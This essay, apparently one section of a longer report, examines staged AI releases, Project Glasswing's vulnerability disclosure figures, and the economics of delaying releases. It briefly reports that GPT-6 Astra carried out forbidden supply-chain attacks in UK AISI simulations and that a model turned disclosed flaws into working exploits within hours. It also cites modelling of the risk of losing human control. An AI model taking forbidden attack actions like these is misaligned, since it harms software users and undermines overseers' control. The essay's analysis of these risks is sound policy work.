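A plainly wrong answer from a hosted chatbot usually meets all four. If the model starts giving the wrong opening hours for every pharmacy, some users will find out the same day and complain, and the developer can switch back to the old version. An invented drug dosage is harder to catch, because a patient who trusts the answer may never connect it with feeling ill a week later. The developer then needs staff or automated tools to check answers, since complaints will understate the problem.

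Slow psychological harm mostly fails the first condition. A new version might encourage some people to rely on it so heavily that they withdraw from their friends after about 90 days. If the developer gives it to 1% of users, then to 10% after two weeks and to everyone after four, the rest will have been using it for at least two months when the first people begin to suffer. The first step would have to last longer than the harm takes to develop, and the developer would need a similar group on the old version for comparison, because people become lonely for many other reasons. The developer would also have to measure the right things. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, and went ahead because those users seemed to like it.

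Concealed attackers pose another difficulty because they may be rare. If one user in 100,000 is a capable attacker, a first step of 1,000 randomly chosen users has only about a 1% chance of including one. This protects people while the step lasts, but if nothing goes wrong, the developer learns almost nothing about what attackers will do later. An attacker who does get in early can behave normally until access widens. Since attackers don't report what they find, the developer has to search its logs for misuse, and even then a single attacker may do so much damage that the small number of users doesn't matter. Choosing the first users carefully helps more than keeping their number small, and some developers use this step to give defenders early access.

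Outside researchers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access, and the board could pick people who use the model in ways the developer had not considered.

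Published weights do not meet the last condition for any kind of harm, because the developer cannot recall them. A plan to keep weights private during the early steps can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The case for small, frequent releases

Many software engineers, by contrast, think the dangerous release is the large one that follows a long wait. If a new version contains 500 changes and something breaks, any of them could be responsible, and going back to the old version loses the other 499. With only five changes, the fault is easier to find and undoing the release loses less. Google recommends small, frequent releases for this reason, and adds that fixes also reach users sooner. Its engineers use canaries as well, so their objection is to long intervals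 and large jumps more than to cautious first steps.

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its web browser, Firefox, every six weeks instead of many months apart. After the first of these releases, it claimed that "small, frequent releases improve quality, too". *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) compared versions from before and after the change, using crash reports, bug reports and the time the browser ran before crashing. Under the faster schedule, users did not encounter significantly more bugs and programmers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started using it. One possible reason is that programmers had to merge separate lines of work more often.

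Other research on Firefox is less encouraging about repairs. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues note in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* that rapid releases leave less time for testing, and that early studies found they fix a smaller proportion of reported bugs. Users may also have to wait for finished repairs. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay of Fixed Issues* (2017) builds on earlier work which found that 98% of finished fixes and features missed at least one release when Firefox was releasing rapidly.

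These studies make it hard to argue that Firefox became much safer or much more dangerous. They follow one project through one change of schedule, while its code, its users and the websites they visited were also changing. Google warns about this kind of before-and-after comparison, and this one covers two years. The studies are good at measuring crashes, which a browser can report automatically, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

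Supporters of frequent releases also cite DORA, a research programme backed by Google Cloud that surveys software teams each year about how fast they deliver changes and how reliable those changes are. The survey covers far more teams than a study of one browser. It can show that speed and reliability tend to go together, but it can't easily show that speed causes reliability. A team with good automated tests and a quick way to undo mistakes can release often and break very little, while a team that copied only the schedule might break a lot.

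The latest edition, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), is mainly about teams that use AI to write software. It draws on about 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of interviews, according to TechTarget. DORA concludes that AI magnifies the strengths and weaknesses an organisation already has, which suggests that the surrounding practices matter more than speed. DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, has reported from its own data that the industries delivering changes most slowly rate their software's quality highest. This is weak evidence against frequent releases, because it comes from a vendor and measures perceived quality, but it suggests that speed and quality do not always go together.

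OpenAI's case for releasing AI models in stages starts with GPT-2. In May 2019 it said that staging gives people time to assess each model and its impact, and to discuss its effects on society, before the next one arrives. On this view, people who have experience with several modest models are better prepared for a powerful one than people who first encounter it after years of secret development. Zhang's point about Photoshop supports this, at least for deception. But the evidence is one company's account of its own releases, with no comparison group, and it covers only effects the company or its partners could observe. A company that earns money from each release also has a reason to favour this view.

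For AI models, the larger problem is keeping the changes small, because retraining can alter many behaviours at once. In UK AISI's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and months of public experience with Sol would have been a poor guide to the size of the increase. The engineers' argument applies better to the parts around the model, such as a filter on requests or the standing instructions the model receives, because a developer can change these one at a time and restore them within minutes.

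## Giving defenders a head start

A staged release protects people from faults in the new system itself, but premise A3, that defenders use the interval, is about faults in everyone else's software.

The largest trial of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. By November, Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software alone. Critics and supporters disagree about how well the repairs are going, partly because they use different totals to calculate the share of flaws repaired.

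### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program that lets an attacker read other people's files. If she publishes it immediately, users can protect themselves, but attackers learn about it at the same time. If she says nothing, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They release a repair, called a patch, and the researcher publishes the details later. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, gives the industry's usual timing for publication as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise ignore the researcher's report.

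The 45 days give users time to install the patch. They need to do so quickly, because a patch also shows attackers where the mistake was. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team says the company's model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start with a tool that finds thousands of flaws, rather than on a single flaw as ordinary disclosure does. The tool was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It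 had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both before the announcement.

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses of such models.

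On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, defenders had until some time between December 2026 and June 2027.

### A simple model of patching

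The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders patch. Suppose they patch half of the remaining known flaws every m days. After a head start of h days, the share still open is 2^(−h/m).

If m is 90 days, a head start of 60 days leaves 63% of the flaws open, and a head start of 180 days leaves 25%. Only the ratio of h to m matters, so patching twice as fast reduces the share of open flaws as much as doubling the head start. If m is 45 days, a 60-day head start leaves 40% open, the same as a 120-day head start when m is 90 days.

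The formula covers only flaws that someone has reported to the people who can fix them. If defenders have reported a share f of the flaws that attackers will be able to find, the share still open when the head start ends is 1 − f + f·2^(−h/m). When f is one half and m is 90, a 180-day head start leaves 62.5% of the flaws open, compared with 25% if defenders had reported them all. A longer head start can't bring that share below 50% unless defenders report more flaws.

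### The first results

By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but this is still good evidence for A3, because an organisation with early access and its own engineers repaired hundreds of flaws in its own code within weeks.

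Results were slower for the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. The model produced 23,019 candidate flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of this severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

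Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days, Anthropic could miss patches that maintainers released without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

It also said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. That average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which early in a programme are bound to be the ones patched quickly. If it covered every reported flaw, and patching followed the simple model, only about 1% would still be open after 60 days.

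In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was suspicious of these figures. He welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Coordinated disclosure makes this secrecy hard to avoid at first, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It also means outsiders have to judge the programme by totals from the company that runs it.

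### From May to November

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The totals cover flaws of every severity, so the May figures for reports and patches are higher than the 530 and 75 above.

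| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

These totals give a rough idea of m for open-source projects. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by then were still open 164 days later. In the simple model, that makes m about 227 days. At that pace, a 60-day head start leaves 83% of known flaws open, and a 180-day head start leaves 58% open.

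The true m could be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated one another, and it probably still misses some patches. Both problems make patching look slower than it is. The true m could also be higher, since many of the 629 patches must have been for flaws reported after May.

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on a publicly available model, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So m may be weeks for a company like Mozilla and most of a year for a volunteer project, and a head start of the same length would help the company far more.

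### What the 217 fixes are a share of

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings. Anthropic first lists each one as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the details haven't changed.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, went through them and found only 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the rest: 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings, 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 193 that it had not yet reported. Without the duplicates and withdrawn findings, 5,276 entries remain. Poireault calls these validated,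 which is too strong, because Anthropic reports some findings to maintainers without an outside check.

The 217 fixes are 0.57% of all 37,966 candidates and 4.1% of the 5,276. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone checks it. Maintainers can't patch a flaw they haven't heard about, so the 0.57% mostly reflects the queue of unchecked candidates. The queue still matters for A3, since a real flaw in it stays open to attackers. The 4.1% is a better measure of what has happened to the findings that Anthropic has reported or is about to report.

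Neither percentage fits the dashboard, which shows 629 patches. The dashboard and the ledger also disagreed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. The ledger may be slower to record fixes, but this is a guess. Until Anthropic explains the difference, both counts of the flaws maintainers fixed in those two months warrant some caution.

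Both counts also leave out the fixes that partners made to their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. Anthropic has given totals for what its partners found but not for what they fixed, so their fixes, which were probably the most successful part of the programme, are the hardest part to measure.

### VulnCheck's criticism

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity writes that the ledger "looks like a staggering failure". Besides citing the 217 fixes, he traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic. That is about 0.5% of the 93,450 entries published in 2026 up to then. He knew of only two of the 442 that attackers had used, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

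The count of 442 flaws probably understates the programme's effect. Garrity could count only flaws with a visible link to Anthropic, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to say which model it used. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that the number of serious flaws in the catalogue jumped after Anthropic and OpenAI began helping defenders search for them. That help may explain the jump, but other people were also using AI to look for flaws by then.

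The low number of attacks is hard to interpret. If defenders patch a flaw before attackers discover it, nobody exploits it, so a successful head start can look like an unnecessary one. Garrity also told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though the number of published flaws was far higher. This counts against the idea that AI had already caused a surge in attacks. But it is little evidence of what would happen if attackers got a model as good as Mythos Preview, which the head start was meant to prepare defenders for.

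One of Garrity's other criticisms seems to be mistaken. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and he took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But a "duplicate" in the ledger is a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. He had better evidence for this worry in September, when he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

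### How good the reports are

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%) as real. The confirmed findings include flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. Maintainers can therefore reject a report that Anthropic counts as a success.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have rejected many of Anthropic's reports. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had received 45 by 6 November. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, which was 76% of the 25 it had ruled on. It had confirmed the other six as low-severity flaws and had not yet ruled on the remaining nine.

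This is far from 94.2%, but curl is only one project. VulnCheck links its reports to Anthropic's new scanning service, which sends the model's findings to maintainers without human review, so the outside firms may never have seen them.

Other evidence on the scanner is more favourable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test in which professional security testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's usual rules, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could run. Anthropic published the test results, but Arapov,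 like Stenberg, receives the reports. Their projects seem to have had different experiences.

The model also tends to overrate severity. In September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. When so many flaws are rated high or critical, the ratings don't help maintainers with limited time much in deciding which reports to read first.

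### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic says progress is slow because people can't check the findings fast enough. On 8 October it said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

If the outside firms did all 6,376 of their reviews after 7 April, they averaged about 31 a day. By 2 November Anthropic had also reported 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, which left roughly 28,000 candidates. At that rate, the firms would need about another two and a half years to review them, even if the models found nothing more.

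Maintainers who sign up for the new service, OSS Scanner, get the model's reports without waiting in the queue. Each report includes instructions for reproducing the flaw, and some suggest a patch. The 90-day deadline does not apply to these reports unless Anthropic later validates them. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports and have time for more.

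This speeds up reporting, but maintainers now have to check the reports. Many of them were struggling before Glasswing started. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers receiving large numbers of AI-written reports, many vague or wrong. In the simple model, OSS Scanner raises f, the share of flaws reported, but it could also raise m if maintainers spend their time rejecting bad reports instead of writing patches.

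Anthropic is also trying to lower m. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund of credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate part of that work. Many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches. A maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else, and credits for using a model don't pay for that time.

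If checking and patching are the bottleneck, withholding the model from the public for another six months will do little for open-source projects unless they also get more help. Defenders do use the extra time, as A3 claims, but how much they get done depends more on staff than on the length of the delay.

### Who gets early access

Any head start of this kind favours the organisations the developer picks. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large technology companies, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Early use of the best tool for finding flaws could help them win customers from smaller rivals. Small software companies outside the programme had to search their code with weaker models, and they would have had no head start if attackers got something similar to Mythos Preview before they did.

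Anthropic chose the organisations that joined in June by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Much of the benefit also goes to outsiders, because a patch to Windows or Firefox protects everyone who installs it. Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

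This reply works well for widely shared software but poorly for programs that only one hospital or water company uses, because nobody else will patch them. Anthropic itself said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had been given access by then.

Since August, Anthropic has let customers with a Claude Enterprise plan scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. They can't give the model other instructions, such as asking it to write an attack. This reaches many more defenders than Glasswing did and carries less risk than direct access. Some risk remains because most companies' programs include open-source components, and a report on one company's code may describe a flaw that thousands of others share.

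OpenAI divided access differently in September 2026. It made GPT-6 Astra widely available with safeguards that refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks, and allowed only a small group of testers to use the model's full cyber abilities. It planned to give more defenders less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak. Ordinary users therefore didn't have to wait for the model's other abilities. But the widely available model still has the dangerous abilities, so the head start lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. Under Anthropic's original arrangement, an attacker first had to obtain an approved organisation's account or the model's weights.

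Anthropic has moved closer to this approach. It released Claude Fable 5, which made the Mythos 5 model broadly available while blocking cyber work that could help either attackers or defenders. On 6 October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

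Governments can also decide who has access. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering scans with Mythos 5 by 21 August, but defenders who depend on a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it while the flaws it found remain unfixed.

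## When waiting is worth its cost

While a developer tests a system, tries it on a few users or gives defenders early access, everyone else goes without it. Premise A4 is that the benefits of this delay outweigh the harms. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and wilderness. Their main finding is that waiting can have value of its own when a choice is permanent and better information is coming.

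### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who wait a year can still build the road, but once they build it, they can't get the forest back. If they will know more next year about what the forest is worth, but decide now by comparing totals using today's best estimate of that value, they will build too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

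Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this follows from a general inequality. If A and B are the uncertain payoffs of two options, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

Planners who learn the payoffs before choosing can expect to do at least as well as planners who choose first, because they can always make the same choice. Arrow and Fisher called the difference in expected payoff quasi-option value. It is zero if nothing the planners could learn would change their choice.

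Acting now can be right even when waiting has some value. Arrow and Fisher said that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. Its irreversibility counts against it, but its benefits may be large enough to outweigh that.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new AI system is benign with probability 0.9, in which case it brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it is harmful, and releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 150. The units are arbitrary, and benefits in the second period count as much as those in the first.

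| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Releases now, and can't undo the harm | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 |
| Waits one period and learns the truth | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Releases now, and can stop early harm at a loss of 30 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 |
| Waits one period, learns nothing, and releases | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as releasing now, because it avoids an expected loss of 15 and gives up 9 in expected benefits from the first period. A developer that asks only whether release does more good than harm will still release now, because that also has a positive value.

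The other two rows show how easily this changes. If the developer can stop early harm at a loss of 30, releasing now is the best choice. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble a period later with half the benefits left, and would do better never to release. OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance.

Whether to wait also depends on the probability of harm. If it is 5%, releasing now is worth 11.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The two are equal at 6.25%, so releasing now is better when the risk is small enough, even if the harm would be irreversible and waiting would remove all uncertainty about it.

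Real tests can miss harmful systems. If testing during the first period catches a harmful system with probability q, and the developer releases whenever the tests find nothing, waiting is worth 15q − 6. This is more than the 3 from releasing at once only if q is above 0.6. In this example, a developer whose tests would miss half of all harmful systems should therefore either find better tests or release at once.

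### Using the time to reduce the danger

Developers can also use the delay to make the system safer. In the example, if they halve the chance that it is harmful but learn nothing about whether it is, releasing a period later is worth 2, still slightly less than releasing now. They would have to bring the chance of harm below about 4.4% for waiting to be better.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models this use of time for a leading AI company whose systems are getting better at AI research. He asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing human control below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. In his scenario, the final model without protection carries about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power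 to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.

One way to keep both promises is to do safety research first and then follow the normal development path. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. That trade would be well worth making. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, there is no way to keep both promises.

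Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan fits both it and the 75% to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His model is more useful for showing what A4 depends on than for predicting how much risk a pause would remove.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for starting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the value of waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. They make four main assumptions:

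- the new technology may lead to a disaster, and nobody knows in advance whether or when;
- if a disaster comes, some of the sectors already using the technology can't switch back;
- the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities;
- people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same rate however many sectors use the technology.

Each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors switch first and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

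If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60. Putting their numbers into their rule for switching shows that the first sectors should start after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Although it starts sooner, the faster-growing technology takes longer to adopt fully because its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

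These figures shouldn't guide the release of a single chatbot, because they describe adoption across a whole economy and depend on rough inputs, such as the assumption that half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

They also say that a better technology should spread sooner, though still gradually, in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. Faster adoption can also be right if regulation or other measures can prevent misuse. If early use teaches people about the harms, it may be worth experimenting in a few sectors, but they leave this possibility to later work.

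### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans starts from that last possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning", because it doesn't require anyone to adopt the technology. He thinks many harms from AI appear only in real use, since they depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory study could easily detect the loss of motivation but miss the later benefits.

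If harm appears only through use and the developer can reverse the release, it can be right to release a system even when its immediate expected value is negative. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of harm that the developer can stop at a loss of 30, the first period has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. By the second period the developer knows whether the system is harmful and can expect another 7 from keeping a benign one in use, for a total of 5. If it had waited, it would have faced the same expected loss of 2 later, with no further period in which to benefit from what it learned. But if laboratory tests could have shown in the meantime whether the system was harmful, waiting would have been worth 7.

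Gans is more cautious about irreversible adoption. In his model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the fraction of full adoption reached, so a larger first step makes harm more likely to be discovered but also makes more of it permanent. If expected benefits and harms exactly balance, and later benefits count as much as early ones, the best first step is half of full adoption. Optimists should still hold back somewhat, while mild pessimists may have a reason to adopt a little in order to learn.

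In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) also argues for making AI adoption easier to reverse. In the two-period example, being able to stop early harm raises the value of releasing now from 3 to 15, which supports his argument.

### How much use it takes to learn

The same disagreement came up over land development forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, said it depended on two questions of fact: whether people can get the information only by developing the land, and if so, how much they have to develop. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil is under the seabed, but it can do so with a few exploratory wells. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

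For AI, the second question may matter more. Suppose the developer can learn whether the system in the original example is harmful only through use, but releasing it to 1% of users for one period is enough to find out. If the loss is proportional to the number of users, this first step risks only 1.5. The developer gets 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 8.94, almost as much as if it had learned the truth before any release. On Gans's assumption, however, a 1% release has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. The developer then learns almost nothing from a first period without visible harm, and a plan to proceed to full release after such a period is worth about −5.8.

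Which assumption fits depends on the kind of failure. A faulty answer that appears once in 100,000 sessions will probably turn up in the small first stage of a large company's release, as calculated earlier. An effect on schools or public debate may not appear until most people use the system, which is closer to Gans's assumption. Testers can find some harms without any public use, as UK AISI did when it discovered GPT-6 Astra's forbidden supply-chain attacks in a simulation. So Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is stronger for dangerous abilities that testers can provoke, while Gans's argument is stronger for a system's effects on its users, provided the developer can withdraw the system.

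Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one model. A regulator has to control a company whose technology can't be scaled back, and doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps the technology's scale at each date and adjusts the cap as information arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it cares less about harm than society does, society should welcome the delay.

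This supports staged release in general, but it doesn't settle how high the cap should be. The regulator still has to estimate what people will learn from using the system and what they will learn as time passes.

### Benefits forgone and defenders without tools

Opponents of delay say that it also has victims, who are harder to identify than those of a bad release. If a system would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients whom it could have saved will die during a year of extra testing. Gans adds that there is already good evidence of AI's benefits, while many of the harms remain uncertain, and that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites a study of medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that legal liability would be extended.

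Supporters of caution can reply that A4 already includes these losses, but that works only if they make the comparison honestly. Doubling the benefits in the example to 20 a period makes releasing now worth 21 and waiting worth 18, so a sufficiently useful system should be released now even with a 10% chance of irreversible harm. The length of the delay also matters. With the original benefits, a developer that can learn the truth in a tenth of a period gives up 0.9 instead of 9, and waiting is worth 17.1. Some losses don't shrink in proportion to the delay, however. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that a delay may miss a window of opportunity altogether.

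Waiting also isn't always safe. The OECD gives the example of a government that postpones climate policy to learn more while warming continues, some of which is also irreversible. Similarly, while a developer waits, attackers continue to exploit flaws that a better model might have helped defenders fix. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 6 more than releasing now. If the system would prevent more than 6 in harm from attacks during the first period, the developer should release it now.

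Project Glasswing offered restricted access, the natural alternative to making everyone wait, but it reached only a small fraction of the organisations that Anthropic thought would need such tools. Waiting harms those left out, though it does less harm to volunteer projects that lack people more than tools.

### Whether delay leads to a larger jump

Another objection is that delay postpones the shock and makes it bigger. Suppose a developer that releases a better model every four months holds everything back for a year while continuing to train. The public then gets three models' worth of progress at once. Users haven't learned the weaknesses of the versions in between, and regulators and defenders have had no practice with them. Software engineers have the same worry about a release with 500 changes.

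Stopping training as well may not solve this, because companies will keep building data centres. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, and research speed rises in proportion to its square root. A company that pauses for a year and then devotes the same share of its computing power to research will therefore advance twice as fast as it did before the pause.

But the company doesn't have to use its computers this way. With four times as much computing power, it could follow its original path at the original pace with an eighth of its computers doing research instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Competition may push it to make the jump that the delay allows, which is a serious weakness in this reply. Gan's model also can't show whether a fast advance is more dangerous than a slow one over the same distance, because he assumes that the danger depends only on how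 far the technology moves.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit doesn't fully prevent large jumps either. It caps the total scale at each date, so a company that has stayed well below the cap can later catch up in one step. A regulator worried about such jumps would also need to limit the size of each step.

The objection is strongest against a long general pause that ends on a fixed date, and much weaker against a delay of weeks for one model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users went straight from version 6 to version 6.2 less than three months after version 6's release. A developer can also release the intermediate models in order once it has tested them, which takes longer but gives people the practice they would otherwise miss.

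### Who should have to prove what

In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. They wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) puts that burden on anyone who wants to restrict powerful open models. It argues that these models should be legal by default, and that restricting them requires confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

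Both rules give the wrong answer in some versions of the two-period example because they leave out what people would learn by waiting. With a 5% chance of harm, few people would call the system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but releasing it now is better than waiting. With a 10% chance, nobody can say with confidence that the system is harmful, yet waiting is three times as valuable as releasing now.

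The August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers also relied on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend now, because by September 2026 OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability. The commentary's warning that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies still holds.

Another reason to ask more of developers is that they know the most about their systems but don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies in this position adopt a dangerous technology too early. If the developer in the example would bear only a third of the loss of 150, releasing now is worth 13 to the developer but only 3 to society. The developer would release now, and could sincerely say that release was worth the risk.

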